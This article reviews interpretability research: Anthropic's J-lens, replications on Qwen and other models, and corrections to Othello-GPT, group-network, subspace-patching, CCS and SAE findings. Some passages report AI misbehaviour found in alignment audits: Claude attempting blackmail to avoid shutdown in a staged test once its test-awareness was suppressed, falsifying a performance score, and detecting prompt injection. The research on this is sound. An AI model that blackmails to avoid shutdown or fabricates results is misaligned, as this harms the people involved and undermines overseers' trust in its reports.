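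The pragmatic claim is that the J-lens is useful, for example in alignment audits, where researchers test a model for harmful or deceptive behaviour. Nanda is somewhat persuaded and wants to use it on Google's Gemini models. He expects it to help auditors find hypotheses they might otherwise miss, but also to produce many false alarms. He was impressed by one of Anthropic's cases, in which Claude searched the web, received fabricated results about Anthropic and left them out of its answer without explanation. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", which suggests that Claude had interpreted the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

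Nanda is more doubtful about an experiment on awareness of being tested. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. When Anthropic's team removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "simulation", Claude wrote this in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Nanda points out that the intervention may only have stopped Claude from writing such words. What a model has written affects what it does next, so the change in behaviour might not reveal much about its unwritten reasoning.

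Nanda doesn't take a firm position on the philosophical claim that the cognitive space is analogous to a global workspace. He doesn't feel qualified to judge it and finds it the least interesting of the four claims.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used an advance draft of the paper to test the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They computed the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and had to write new test questions suited to a weaker model.

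| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B | Nanda's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Swaps had a weak but positive effect | Replicated |
| Layer structure | Similar bands, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle | Broadly similar |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success | Replicated |
| Multilingual | Both reading and swapping worked | Replicated |
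| Typos | Worked | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores | Replicated, because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked high |
| Multi-hop recall | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step | Confounded, probably because the questions were too easy |
| Poetry | Failed | Possibly an error by the team or a weaker model |
| Arithmetic | Failed | Possibly an error by the team or a weaker model |

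Nanda considers a rival account of the multi-hop result for the champagne question. On this account, the model adds a general direction for Frenchness to a direction for capital cities, and the sum happens to point to "Paris", without the model ever moving from France to Paris. Replacing France with Japan would then produce "Tokyo" even though the model had skipped the intermediate step. If this were right, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should work about equally well at the same depth. In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect earlier, which counts against the rival account. In Qwen it did not, so the replication can't rule out the rival account for that model.

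Nanda concludes that his team replicated the core claims. That is fair for the lens itself, since it found meaningful words in another company's model and some of the swaps worked. But in Anthropic's evidence, the multi-step experiments, including the rhyming couplets and the arithmetic, impressed him most. He was only mildly interested in the multilingual ones, which he thought might have a mundane explanation. On Qwen, the multilingual test succeeded, multi-hop recall was confounded, and poetry and arithmetic failed. His replication therefore adds little to the evidence that convinced him most.

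His explanations for the failures are plausible. Qwen is less capable than Claude, and no one can find a planned rhyme in a model that can't plan one. To tell whether these explanations are right or the models really differ, someone would need to test Qwen on a task it does well without writing out its steps, and check the team's code. Until then, the explanations are guesses and the failures are weak evidence against the claim.

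The exercise took little effort or computing power. According to Nanda, a coding agent given the paper did most of it well, though he strongly recommends checking its work. Anthropic computed its lens by averaging across 1,000 prompts, but its own comparisons showed that ten work almost as well. Nanda's team also computed a lens from four prompts for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

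The team also reported a new finding about single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that stand for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The lens showed these tokens on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the researchers steered the model away from them, it recognized puns and rhymes less often. They used only two hand-picked prompts for each category and call the result preliminary. Removing the tokens' directions instead of steering against them had little effect.

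### The dispute over the word "space"

On LessWrong, where Anthropic posted a summary of the work, one reader warned that the J-space isn't a subspace of the residual stream, and said several people they had spoken to that morning were confused about this. Another said the name had misled them too, and that a true subspace would have been a more interesting discovery. A third replied that mathematicians use "space" for many things, including sets like this one.

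The paper defines the J-space correctly, so this part of the dispute concerns only the name. More seriously, the second reader also objected that if the vectors together span the whole residual stream, Gurnee and colleagues have found a useful way to identify directions, but not a separate channel for conscious-like information. Some tasks may be unaffected by a swap because they use representations that don't correspond to single tokens, or because the model stores the same information in more than one place.

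This reinterpretation fits the failed swaps with number words, which the paper explains in a similar way. It would also explain why Claude continues to write in Spanish, if the information that guides its writing is stored in a form that the vector for "Spanish" doesn't capture. The experiments show that naming a language depends on that vector and that continuing a passage doesn't. But continuing a passage could still use a workspace, because the J-lens may detect only part of the workspace. A better test would use a lens that could also find concepts longer than one token. If swapping Spanish for French with such a lens changed the language of the continuation, that would be evidence against the paper's division between deliberate and automatic tasks. One reader reported a French continuation after a swap in the online demonstration, but it was a single case, and the meaning had changed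 too.

The same critic asked Nanda why he credited the paper with a discovery when his own commentary argued that something like a cognitive space must exist. Nanda answered that scattered evidence and intuition are different from a detailed study, and that the result could have been otherwise. For example, a concept might not have had roughly the same direction in different contexts. The critic replied that earlier work on steering had already shown that it does. Nanda then pointed to the intermediate steps, which appear in neither the input nor the output, and said the paper had described them far better than anyone before. Neither disputed a measurement, and the exchange clarified what was new.

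### The blog post and the tests that followed

Another reader complained that the blog post oversold the method. The paper acknowledges that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, and compares the two in its appendices. The blog post never mentions the logit lens, so its readers might think the J-lens is a much bigger advance than it is. The complaint is justified, and it shows how a paper's caveats can fail to reach most of its audience.

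This reader also questioned one of Anthropic's examples, in which Claude falsifies a performance score and the lens shows the word "realistic". Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude was trying to make the fake numbers look plausible. The lens finds words the model might soon say, so it sometimes shows candidates for the next few tokens. The reader thought some of the words in this example were just such candidates, since one of them, "improved", was the next word.

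Another person tested how well the lens detects hidden reasoning when the right answer is known. They registered the plan in advance, then gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions about counting and digit sums, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The model sometimes followed the hint and sometimes worked out the correct answer. The tester removed every case where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. They used two styles of hint to choose which words to look for, and tested those words on three other styles. The lens seemed good at suggesting hypotheses, but it detected hidden reasoning no better than a program that counted words in the transcript.

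This is a valuable control, because Anthropic reported suggestive words in its case studies but not how often a simpler tool would have raised the same suspicion. The test covers one small model and one kind of behaviour, and the tester said nothing in it contradicts the results on Claude. But it supports Nanda's expectation that the lens will be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

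Further attempts at replication gave mixed results. One programmer reported that five of six headline findings reproduced on four Qwen and Gemma models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, most clearly on the largest. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, placing it about 11,000th at the earliest layer. The test used 30 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in Anthropic's work, but a repeat with 150 gave almost the same result. Anthropic's finding that ten prompts are nearly enough also suggests that the small sample wasn't to blame. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than Claude, and finding the final answer is a different task from finding an unspoken intermediate step. The result is good evidence that the J-lens isn't better for every model and purpose, but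 it is little evidence about Claude.

An experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tested the claim about verbal report more directly. The experimenter split concept directions into a J-space part and a remainder, then planted one or the other in the model's activations. The model never named a concept planted through the remainder alone, though a separate tool that describes activations in words could almost always name it. When the experimenter combined the J-space part of one concept with the remainder of another, the model named only the concept that supplied the J-space part. This closely matches Anthropic's result, on a different company's model. But the model's ability to report a concept grew smoothly as the experimenter increased $k$, the number of J-lens vectors allowed into the J-space part, so no sharp boundary separated what it could and couldn't report. Gurnee and colleagues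 had called the choice of $k$ somewhat arbitrary.

Readers also noticed that the online demonstration on Neuronpedia was inconsistent with the paper. Its text described Qwen as not thinking about ocean creatures when told not to. In the paper, Claude's J-space often contained a concept it had been told to ignore, though less often than when it had been told to think about it. The person who built the demonstration had already raised this with one of the paper's authors, who said that the effect was subtle and varied with the wording of the prompt. They kept the example because they thought it was neat. Both results can therefore be true, but a visitor who saw only the demonstration would learn the opposite of the paper's finding.

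### Which parts of the claim gained support

The J-lens spread quickly as a tool. On 10 July, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that Neuronpedia offered it for 12 models, and *jspace lenses* provides ready-made versions for five open-weight models. People can use it without accepting Anthropic's explanation of why it works. For example, *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* estimates the cost of running the lens continuously on a deployed model, but its author makes no claim about whether the J-space is a workspace. Nanda's plan to use it on Gemini is a stronger sign of acceptance, but it also requires only that the lens be useful.

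Outside evidence is strongest for the claim that the lens can read unspoken concepts from several models and that some of these concepts affect what the models report. There is good evidence that Claude reasons through such concepts, most of it from Anthropic, but the evidence for other models is uncertain. The workspace explanation gained support before publication, mainly from the experiment on avoiding a named country, but nobody has shown separate modules or broadcasting in the theory's sense. The one test of practical use against a simple baseline found no advantage in detection.

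All the changes that can be traced to particular comments came before publication, when Dehaene and Naccache could ask for experiments and the team was still writing. Most of these changes added evidence, and the clearest correction was to the meaning of the number 25. The public discussion produced better controls and a more precise rival explanation, but by then readers had already learned the name "J-space", and the paper's title states the workspace claim without the qualifications in its text.

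## Cases where later work changed a reviewed result

The workspace claim changed before publication, but other interpretability claims changed after conference reviewers had accepted them, because researchers re-examined the same networks or mathematics. Well-documented examples concern a model that plays Othello, small networks that combine permutations, a method for patching part of an activation, and a probe meant to find which statements a language model represents as true. The disputes were more about how to interpret the measurements than about the measurements themselves.

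### Othello-GPT and the labels on a probe

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Placing a disc flips every line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's discs, so one move can change distant squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They represented each game as a list of squares and trained the model only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or a description of the board.

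The model's first choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the team trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy made illegal choices 0.02 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model's activations encoded the current board position. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, was wrong on at least 20 percent of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent it got on an untrained network. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network. To test whether this information affected the model's moves, the researchers adjusted the activations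 until the non-linear probe classified one square as holding a different disc, then compared the model's moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of errors per position was 2.68 without the adjustment and 0.12 with it.

"Emergent World Representations", published at ICLR in 2023, concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that this representation is "nonlinear in an essential way". The paper included a null baseline and a causal test, which is more than many interpretability papers have, but neither tested the choice of labels.

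Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, reported in a 2023 blog post that a linear probe works after all if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. To see why the labels matter, suppose the activations contain a number $s$ that is $+1$ if the disc on square D3 belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is.

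| About to move ($t$) | Disc on D3 | Relative label | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ($+1$) | Black | Mine | $+1$ |
| White ($-1$) | Black | Yours | $-1$ |
| Black ($+1$) | White | Yours | $-1$ |
| White ($-1$) | White | Mine | $+1$ |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read $s$. A linear probe for "black" needs a score $as + bt + c$ that is positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. The scores in each pair of rows add up to $2c$, so $c$ would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe for "black" can do this, even if it can read whose turn it is. A non-linear probe can multiply $s$ by $t$, which gives $+1$ for every black disc and $-1$ for every white one, so it could have been doing the last step of the calculation itself.

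The relative labels also suit the task better because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours".

The post's causal evidence consisted of a few individual positions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, followed it with systematic tests on the model that Li's team had released. The linear probe for black and white reached at most 75 percent accuracy, the non-linear probe 98.7 percent, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" 99.6 percent. (These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the first paper, because a linear probe on an untrained network scores about 72 percent in that paper and about 35 percent in this one.) Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the model's moves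 as effectively as the older, more complicated method, with 0.10 errors per position.

Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the original paper. The results are consistent with its measurements, because black and white are hard to read off linearly, but they contradict its conclusion that the representation is essentially non-linear. This reinterpretation strengthened the larger claim that the model tracks the board, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-authored both papers, evidently agreed. Nanda and colleagues also caution that whether a representation is linear depends on what one decides to look for. For example, a neuron that stored the square of the distance between two objects would represent distance non-linearly and squared distance linearly.

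Later work has mostly supported the larger claim. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which cites Nanda's post, separately found a linear board representation and showed that intervening on that representation at certain layers changed the model's predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and that their learned features were highly similar.

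Othello-GPT does more than track the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the legal moves correctly before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. Changing the board representation late in the game still changes the model's moves, so the model does use it, perhaps alongside simpler shortcuts, since most of the few empty squares left are legal moves.

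The correction took less than 11 months, from the first paper in October 2022 to the follow-up in September 2023, and it appeared first in a post. Nanda and colleagues presented the reviewed version at a workshop in Singapore in December 2023. The correction came from someone who had examined the network's internals, while readers who commented on the post mostly debated what it implied about larger language models.

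### Two explanations of the same network

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a set of operations a group if it has this property and each operation can be undone. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on several groups. For the five-card group, the network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

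They explained the networks with representation theory, which assigns each operation a matrix so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying matrices. (This is a different sense of "representation" from the usual one in machine learning.) An assignment that can't be split into smaller ones is an irreducible representation, or irrep. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

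$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

On a 12-hour clock, for example, moving forward $k$ hours corresponds to a rotation by $30k$ degrees. To add 5 hours and 9 hours, the network would multiply rotations of 150 and 270 degrees to get 420, which is the same as 60. It would then undo the rotation for each candidate answer. For 2 o'clock, the remaining angle is zero and the trace is $2\cos 0° = 2$. For 3 o'clock, the trace is $2\cos 30° \approx 1.73$. The right answer scores highest because it leaves the identity, the operation that changes nothing, and only the identity has the largest possible trace.

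The evidence looked strong. In the team's main network for five cards, two irreps accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. One consists of 4-by-4 matrices, and the other is a single number, $+1$ if a shuffle takes an even number of swaps and $-1$ if it takes an odd number. When the researchers kept only the part of the logits that these two irreps predict, the loss on test data fell by 70 percent. In ablations, removing the parts that were important under the explanation destroyed performance, and removing the rest didn't harm it. The paper appeared at ICML in 2023.

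In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup and reached what they called completely different conclusions. They argue that the network uses its neurons to check where individual cards go, rather than multiplying matrices.

Take a neuron that tests whether the two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place $i$. The second takes whatever card is in some place $j$ and moves it to place 1. The test succeeds only if $i = j$. The neuron adds a number for $i$ to a number for $j$:

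| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers add up to zero if the places match, and to a positive or negative number if they don't. The network's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect negative sums. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify the shuffle. A set of shuffles that all send a given card to the same place is an example of a coset, which gives the explanation its name.

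Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal interventions, and ICML accepted the paper in 2024. The conference had now published incompatible explanations of the same kind of network in two successive years. Stander's team drew the lesson that even for this kind of network, it is "incredibly difficult" to do interpretability research and be confident in the conclusions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that in every network they examined, each neuron's weights came from a single irrep and were also nearly constant within cosets. A test for either property would therefore succeed whichever explanation was right. The matrix account also lacked an explanation of how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices, while the coset account allowed many choices of numbers, some of which would make a network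 perform badly. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a model for which they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so such results did little to confirm the explanation, although different results could have shown it was wrong.

Their own explanation starts from a detail that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. With three cards, we can draw these vectors as arrows in a plane at 90, 210 and 330 degrees. Each of the six shuffles then rotates or reflects the plane so that the arrows trade places. Suppose a neuron starts with the first arrow, applies the matrix for a shuffle, and measures how far the result points to the right. It can get only three values, 0, −0.87 and 0.87, and each value belongs to the two shuffles that send the first arrow to the same place. Someone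 looking for either cosets or matrix entries would therefore find them in the same neuron.

For five cards there are five such vectors in four dimensions. If $b$ and $b'$ are two of them and $a$ is a fixed direction, then the input to a neuron's ReLU is, up to scaling,

$$b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b' = a^\top\big(\rho(x)^{-1}b - \rho(y)\,b'\big),$$

where $y$ is the first shuffle and $x$ the second. The bracket is zero exactly when $\rho(x)\rho(y)b' = b$, that is, when the two shuffles together carry $b'$ to $b$. This is the card test from the coset account, carried out with matrices. When the neuron does fire, it lowers the scores of answers that would carry $b'$ to $b$. A full set needs $5^2 = 25$ neurons.

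This account also solved a puzzle in the first paper. Networks learned one irrep of the five-card group much more often than another whose matrices are the same size, and the earlier explanations gave no reason to expect the difference. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common irrep and ten for the rare one, so the rare one would need 100 neurons instead of 25.

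The main test was a kind of proof. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which its correct answer beats the others. It then calculates the most the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right on that input. A good explanation should let the program prove high accuracy in less time than trying every input.

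The team tried this on 100 networks. Checking every input took 2.2 seconds on average, while the proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. This is only limited evidence against the coset account, because the team favored a rival explanation, had to translate the coset account into a proof itself, and admits it may have done so too pessimistically. The team claims to understand only about half of the networks, though in many of the others it could identify where the weights departed from its explanation.

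The two accounts were merged 20 months after the first paper and 10 months after the second, in work that first appeared as a paper rather than a post. Later theoretical papers treat the matter as settled. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with the merger and finds that its own analysis matches their main claim. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the study of irreps to arbitrary finite groups.

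Lan and colleagues open their case for auditing with this dispute, and they blame it partly on inconsistent methods. But the second team had copied the first team's setup, and both teams had described their neurons correctly, so common reporting rules would probably not have helped much. Requiring teams to test an explanation on a network where it was known to be false might have helped.

### An illusion in subspace patching

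Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole activation, while subspace patching replaces only the part along one or a few chosen directions, in the hope of isolating one concept. Distributed alignment search uses training to find directions that change the output as desired. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that patching along such a direction can have the desired effect even if the component normally plays no part in the behaviour. This cast doubt on a kind of argument that many papers could use.

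Two numbers are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a component's activation is $(x, y)$. The first number, $x$, is $1$ when the prompt implies France and $-1$ when it implies Japan, but no later part of the model reads it. The second number, $y$, would affect the answer, but it is zero on every normal prompt. The model gets its answer from somewhere else. On the Japan prompt, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo" is

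$$F = -5 + 10y = -5,$$

so the model answers "Tokyo".

Now patch along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from the France activation $h_A = (1,0)$ into the Japan activation $h_B = (-1,0)$:

$$h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second number is now $1$, a value it never takes in normal use, and $F$ rises to $5$. The model answers "Paris". A researcher would naturally conclude that she had found where the component stores the country and that the model uses this information.

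Patching the whole activation gives $(1,0)$, which leaves $F$ at $-5$. Patching $x$ alone gives the same result, and patching $y$ alone changes nothing because $y$ is zero in both prompts. Patching along the diagonal therefore has an effect that patching the whole activation doesn't. The diagonal patch uses the difference between the prompts along a disconnected direction to change the activation along a dormant one. The paper points out that combining this diagonal with others along which the activations barely vary would produce a larger subspace with the same flaw.

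Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Atticus Geiger had led the work on distributed alignment search, and this Wu is not the one who studied groups. They argue that the critics' technical definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. A test based on that definition could therefore reject explanations that the critics accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice came from the way the critics trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the critics' examples with pushing the field forward.

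Neither objection affects the arithmetic above. A successful patch along a learned direction does not by itself show that the model normally uses that direction. Showing that requires further evidence, such as the effect of patching the direction's parts separately. In that sense, the critics narrowed what subspace patching can establish. Researchers still disagree about whether the critics' definition separates bad explanations from good ones, and about how often trained directions are illusory in real models. Experiments could settle the second question, but both sides would have to agree on the tasks, train directions using each other's procedures, and check whether the suspicious directions disappear.

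The critics published an earlier version of their argument as a forum post in 2023, the same year as the paper on distributed alignment search. The correction came quickly, but the two sides never agreed on its final form.

### A probe for truth that needs no labels

Training an ordinary probe for truth requires statements that people have already labelled true or false. This is a problem for questions that people can't answer or often get wrong. Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which ICLR accepted the following year. CCS relies on the logical fact that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, then "no" is wrong.

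The researcher gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe turns the two activations into probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that the answer is true. Training adjusts the probe, without changing the model, to minimize

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that avoids contradiction by answering 50 percent to everything.

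For the question "Is Paris in Japan?", a probe that tracks truth gives $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$, and both terms of the formula are zero. A probe that responds to whether the question mentions Paris gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$, and both terms are again zero. The same is true of a probe for any other yes-or-no property of a question. The formula is also symmetric in $p^+$ and $p^-$, so a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood get the same score, and somebody has to decide afterwards whether a high output means true or false.

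*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved more generally that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition as well as knowledge does. The proof alone doesn't show that CCS fails in practice, because a simple probe can only find features available in the activations, and truth might be the easiest of these to find. The paper therefore also describes experiments in which CCS and similar methods produced classifiers for some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

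*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how this can happen. The most obvious difference between the two versions of each question is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes this difference before training by normalizing the two groups separately. For the "Yes" versions, each activation $\mathcal{M}(x_i^+)$ becomes

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}(x_i^+) = \frac{\mathcal{M}(x_i^+) - \mu^+}{\sigma^+},$$

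where $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the "Yes" activations. The probe then tends to find the next most prominent difference. Burns and colleagues had implicitly assumed that this would be knowledge. If a set of prompts quotes a character's opinions, it could just as well be what that character would say.

Farquhar and colleagues write that existing unsupervised methods "do not discover knowledge". Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because CCS could still find truth on a dataset where truth is the most prominent feature, although a user without labels can't tell whether it is. They did refute the claim that consistency is enough to identify what a model knows. They also conjecture that future unsupervised methods will still have difficulty separating a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

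Forum posts earlier in 2023 had questioned what CCS was finding, and the paper with the proof followed in December, a year after the original CCS paper. Researchers continued to use CCS as a starting point. The 2024 paper accepts the criticism and tries to repair the method by normalizing clusters of similar examples separately. Farquhar and colleagues contributed sanity checks for any successor to CCS.

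### How the corrections arrived

| Claim | Outcome | Time to correction | First appeared in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly | Reinterpreted | Under 11 months | A blog post |
| Group networks multiply matrices, or check cosets | Merged | 20 months after the first paper, 10 after the second | A paper |
| A successful subspace patch shows what the model uses | Narrowed, with the extent in dispute | Within the same year | A forum post |
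| Consistency identifies what a model knows | Refuted as a general claim | A year for the proof, less for the first doubts | Forum posts |

Some of these corrections were easier for reviewers to anticipate than others. Nobody could have found the "mine" and "yours" code or the shuffled vectors just by reading the original manuscripts, because the evidence was in the weights. Reviewers had a fair chance of catching the problems with CCS and subspace patching, since they could have derived the two-number illusion on paper or noticed that a probe for the word "Paris" also gets a perfect score. Other researchers caught these problems later.

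Exact repetition did not produce the correction in any of the four cases. Stander and colleagues came closest by rebuilding an experiment from an earlier paper, but they disagreed with that paper because they described the neurons differently. Rerunning Li's probes with the original labels would have given the same numbers and strengthened a mistaken belief.

These cases are well known because the corrections succeeded, or at least started an interesting argument, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Four corrections among 40 published claims would suggest a much higher rate than four among 4,000, and nobody has counted how many claims received a comparable check. Checks that confirm a result rarely become well known, and some failed checks never enter the record, like the one on the safety paper that zroe1 declined to name.

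The times in the table are also probably too short to be typical. All four original claims date from 2022 or later, so the table can't yet include an error that takes ten years to find. Checking was also easier because the models were small or the objections mathematical, and in the Othello case the weights were already public. The people involved weren't a random sample of researchers either. Nanda co-wrote the corrections to Othello-GPT and subspace patching, as well as the first paper on group networks, which others corrected.

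## Does a successful replication show that the explanation is right?

People have repeated the basic experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) several times since early 2023, mostly with success. Over the same period, researchers have become less sure that SAEs find the concepts a model actually uses.

An SAE takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from those strengths:

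$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The encoder $W_e$ determines when each feature is active, the decoder's directions $d_i$ determine what it adds to the rebuilt activation, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are fixed offsets. In the simplest version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes the total strength, which keeps most features at zero. Neither term depends on whether a feature makes sense to a person or whether the model uses it. If readable features come out anyway, one explanation is that the SAE has found the model's own units. Repeating the training can show that readable features come out again, but other explanations predict that too.

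### The first repeats on forums

In Conjecture's experiments with planted features, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge could tell when an SAE had succeeded, because SAEs of different sizes then agreed. To measure agreement, they compared each direction $d_i$ in one dictionary with every direction $d'_j$ in a larger one and kept the highest cosine similarity,

$$s_i = \max_j \; d_i \cdot d'_j,$$

where all the directions have length one. A score of 1 means that the larger dictionary contains exactly the same direction. In a language model nobody knows the true features, so agreement had to stand in for correctness.

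*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first paper on SAEs, reports that Cunningham and Smith, as well as Huben, partially replicated Conjecture's work. Cunningham and Smith first repeated the experiments on artificial data. They then trained their own six-layer language model with 32 numbers in its residual stream, twice as many as Conjecture's model had, and trained SAEs on its second layer. Most features in a dictionary of 512 had a near-identical match in larger dictionaries, but most features in a dictionary of 2,048 did not, and their similarity scores clustered between about 0.25 and 0.4. Huben simulated random directions and got the same cluster, so those features matched no better than chance.

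The replication also showed that the diagonal lines in the original charts were an artefact. They disappeared once the replicators stopped dividing the sparsity penalty by the dictionary size.

Cunningham and Smith wrote that they had replicated all the core results, and that the texts on which the matching features were most active usually looked interpretable. One feature responded to letters used as variables in equations. But they had not yet compared the features with neurons, and they declined to draw conclusions until they had. They also hadn't tested whether the model used the features. Agreement between two SAEs is weak evidence that it does, because both have the same training objective and would share any bias it causes.

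The replicators later made the missing comparison with neurons. Bricken and colleagues recount that Cunningham used a language model to score features from another six-layer model and found them substantially more interpretable than neurons. This work became a separate paper, which appeared shortly before Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's features and Nanda's repeat

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Claude was also 74 percent accurate at using a description of a feature to tell which tokens the feature made more likely, compared with 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent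 for guessing.

The team also had causal evidence. Switching off a feature for DNA sequences made the model worse at predicting them, and fixing a feature at a high value made the model write text that matched the feature. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit it got from those neurons. They treated this number with caution, and took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

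As a null baseline, the researchers also shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same numbers, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The researchers couldn't make much sense of the others, and concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone would.

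Neel Nanda, whom the team had invited to comment, trained SAEs on a different one-layer model and reported that the core results seemed to replicate. A significant fraction of his features were interpretable. He looked at the first eight outside a group of very rare ones and could make sense of six, though he noted that he hadn't studied this rigorously. He released two trained SAEs, rough code and a tutorial, so others could inspect the features without training anything.

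Nanda's replication therefore supports the claim that SAEs produce readable features in more than one model. It is much weaker evidence that those features belong to the model, because his comment doesn't include blind ratings, a comparison with neurons, or an SAE trained on a random network. As in the earlier Bayes example, the strength of the evidence depends on how often readable features would appear if the explanation were wrong.

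One of Nanda's findings shows that a result can recur without anyone knowing what it means. More than half of the features in his SAE were almost never active, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95 percent of them were active. An SAE trained from another random seed produced the same direction. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the model, but he tried and failed to interpret it.

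A commenter suggested that these features were becoming completely inactive. If training pushes useless features to fire as rarely as possible, it could push them all in the same direction. Nanda found this explanation fairly persuasive. If it is right, the direction recurs because the same training process acts on the same model, and the direction need not represent any concept.

### An Othello model with known answers

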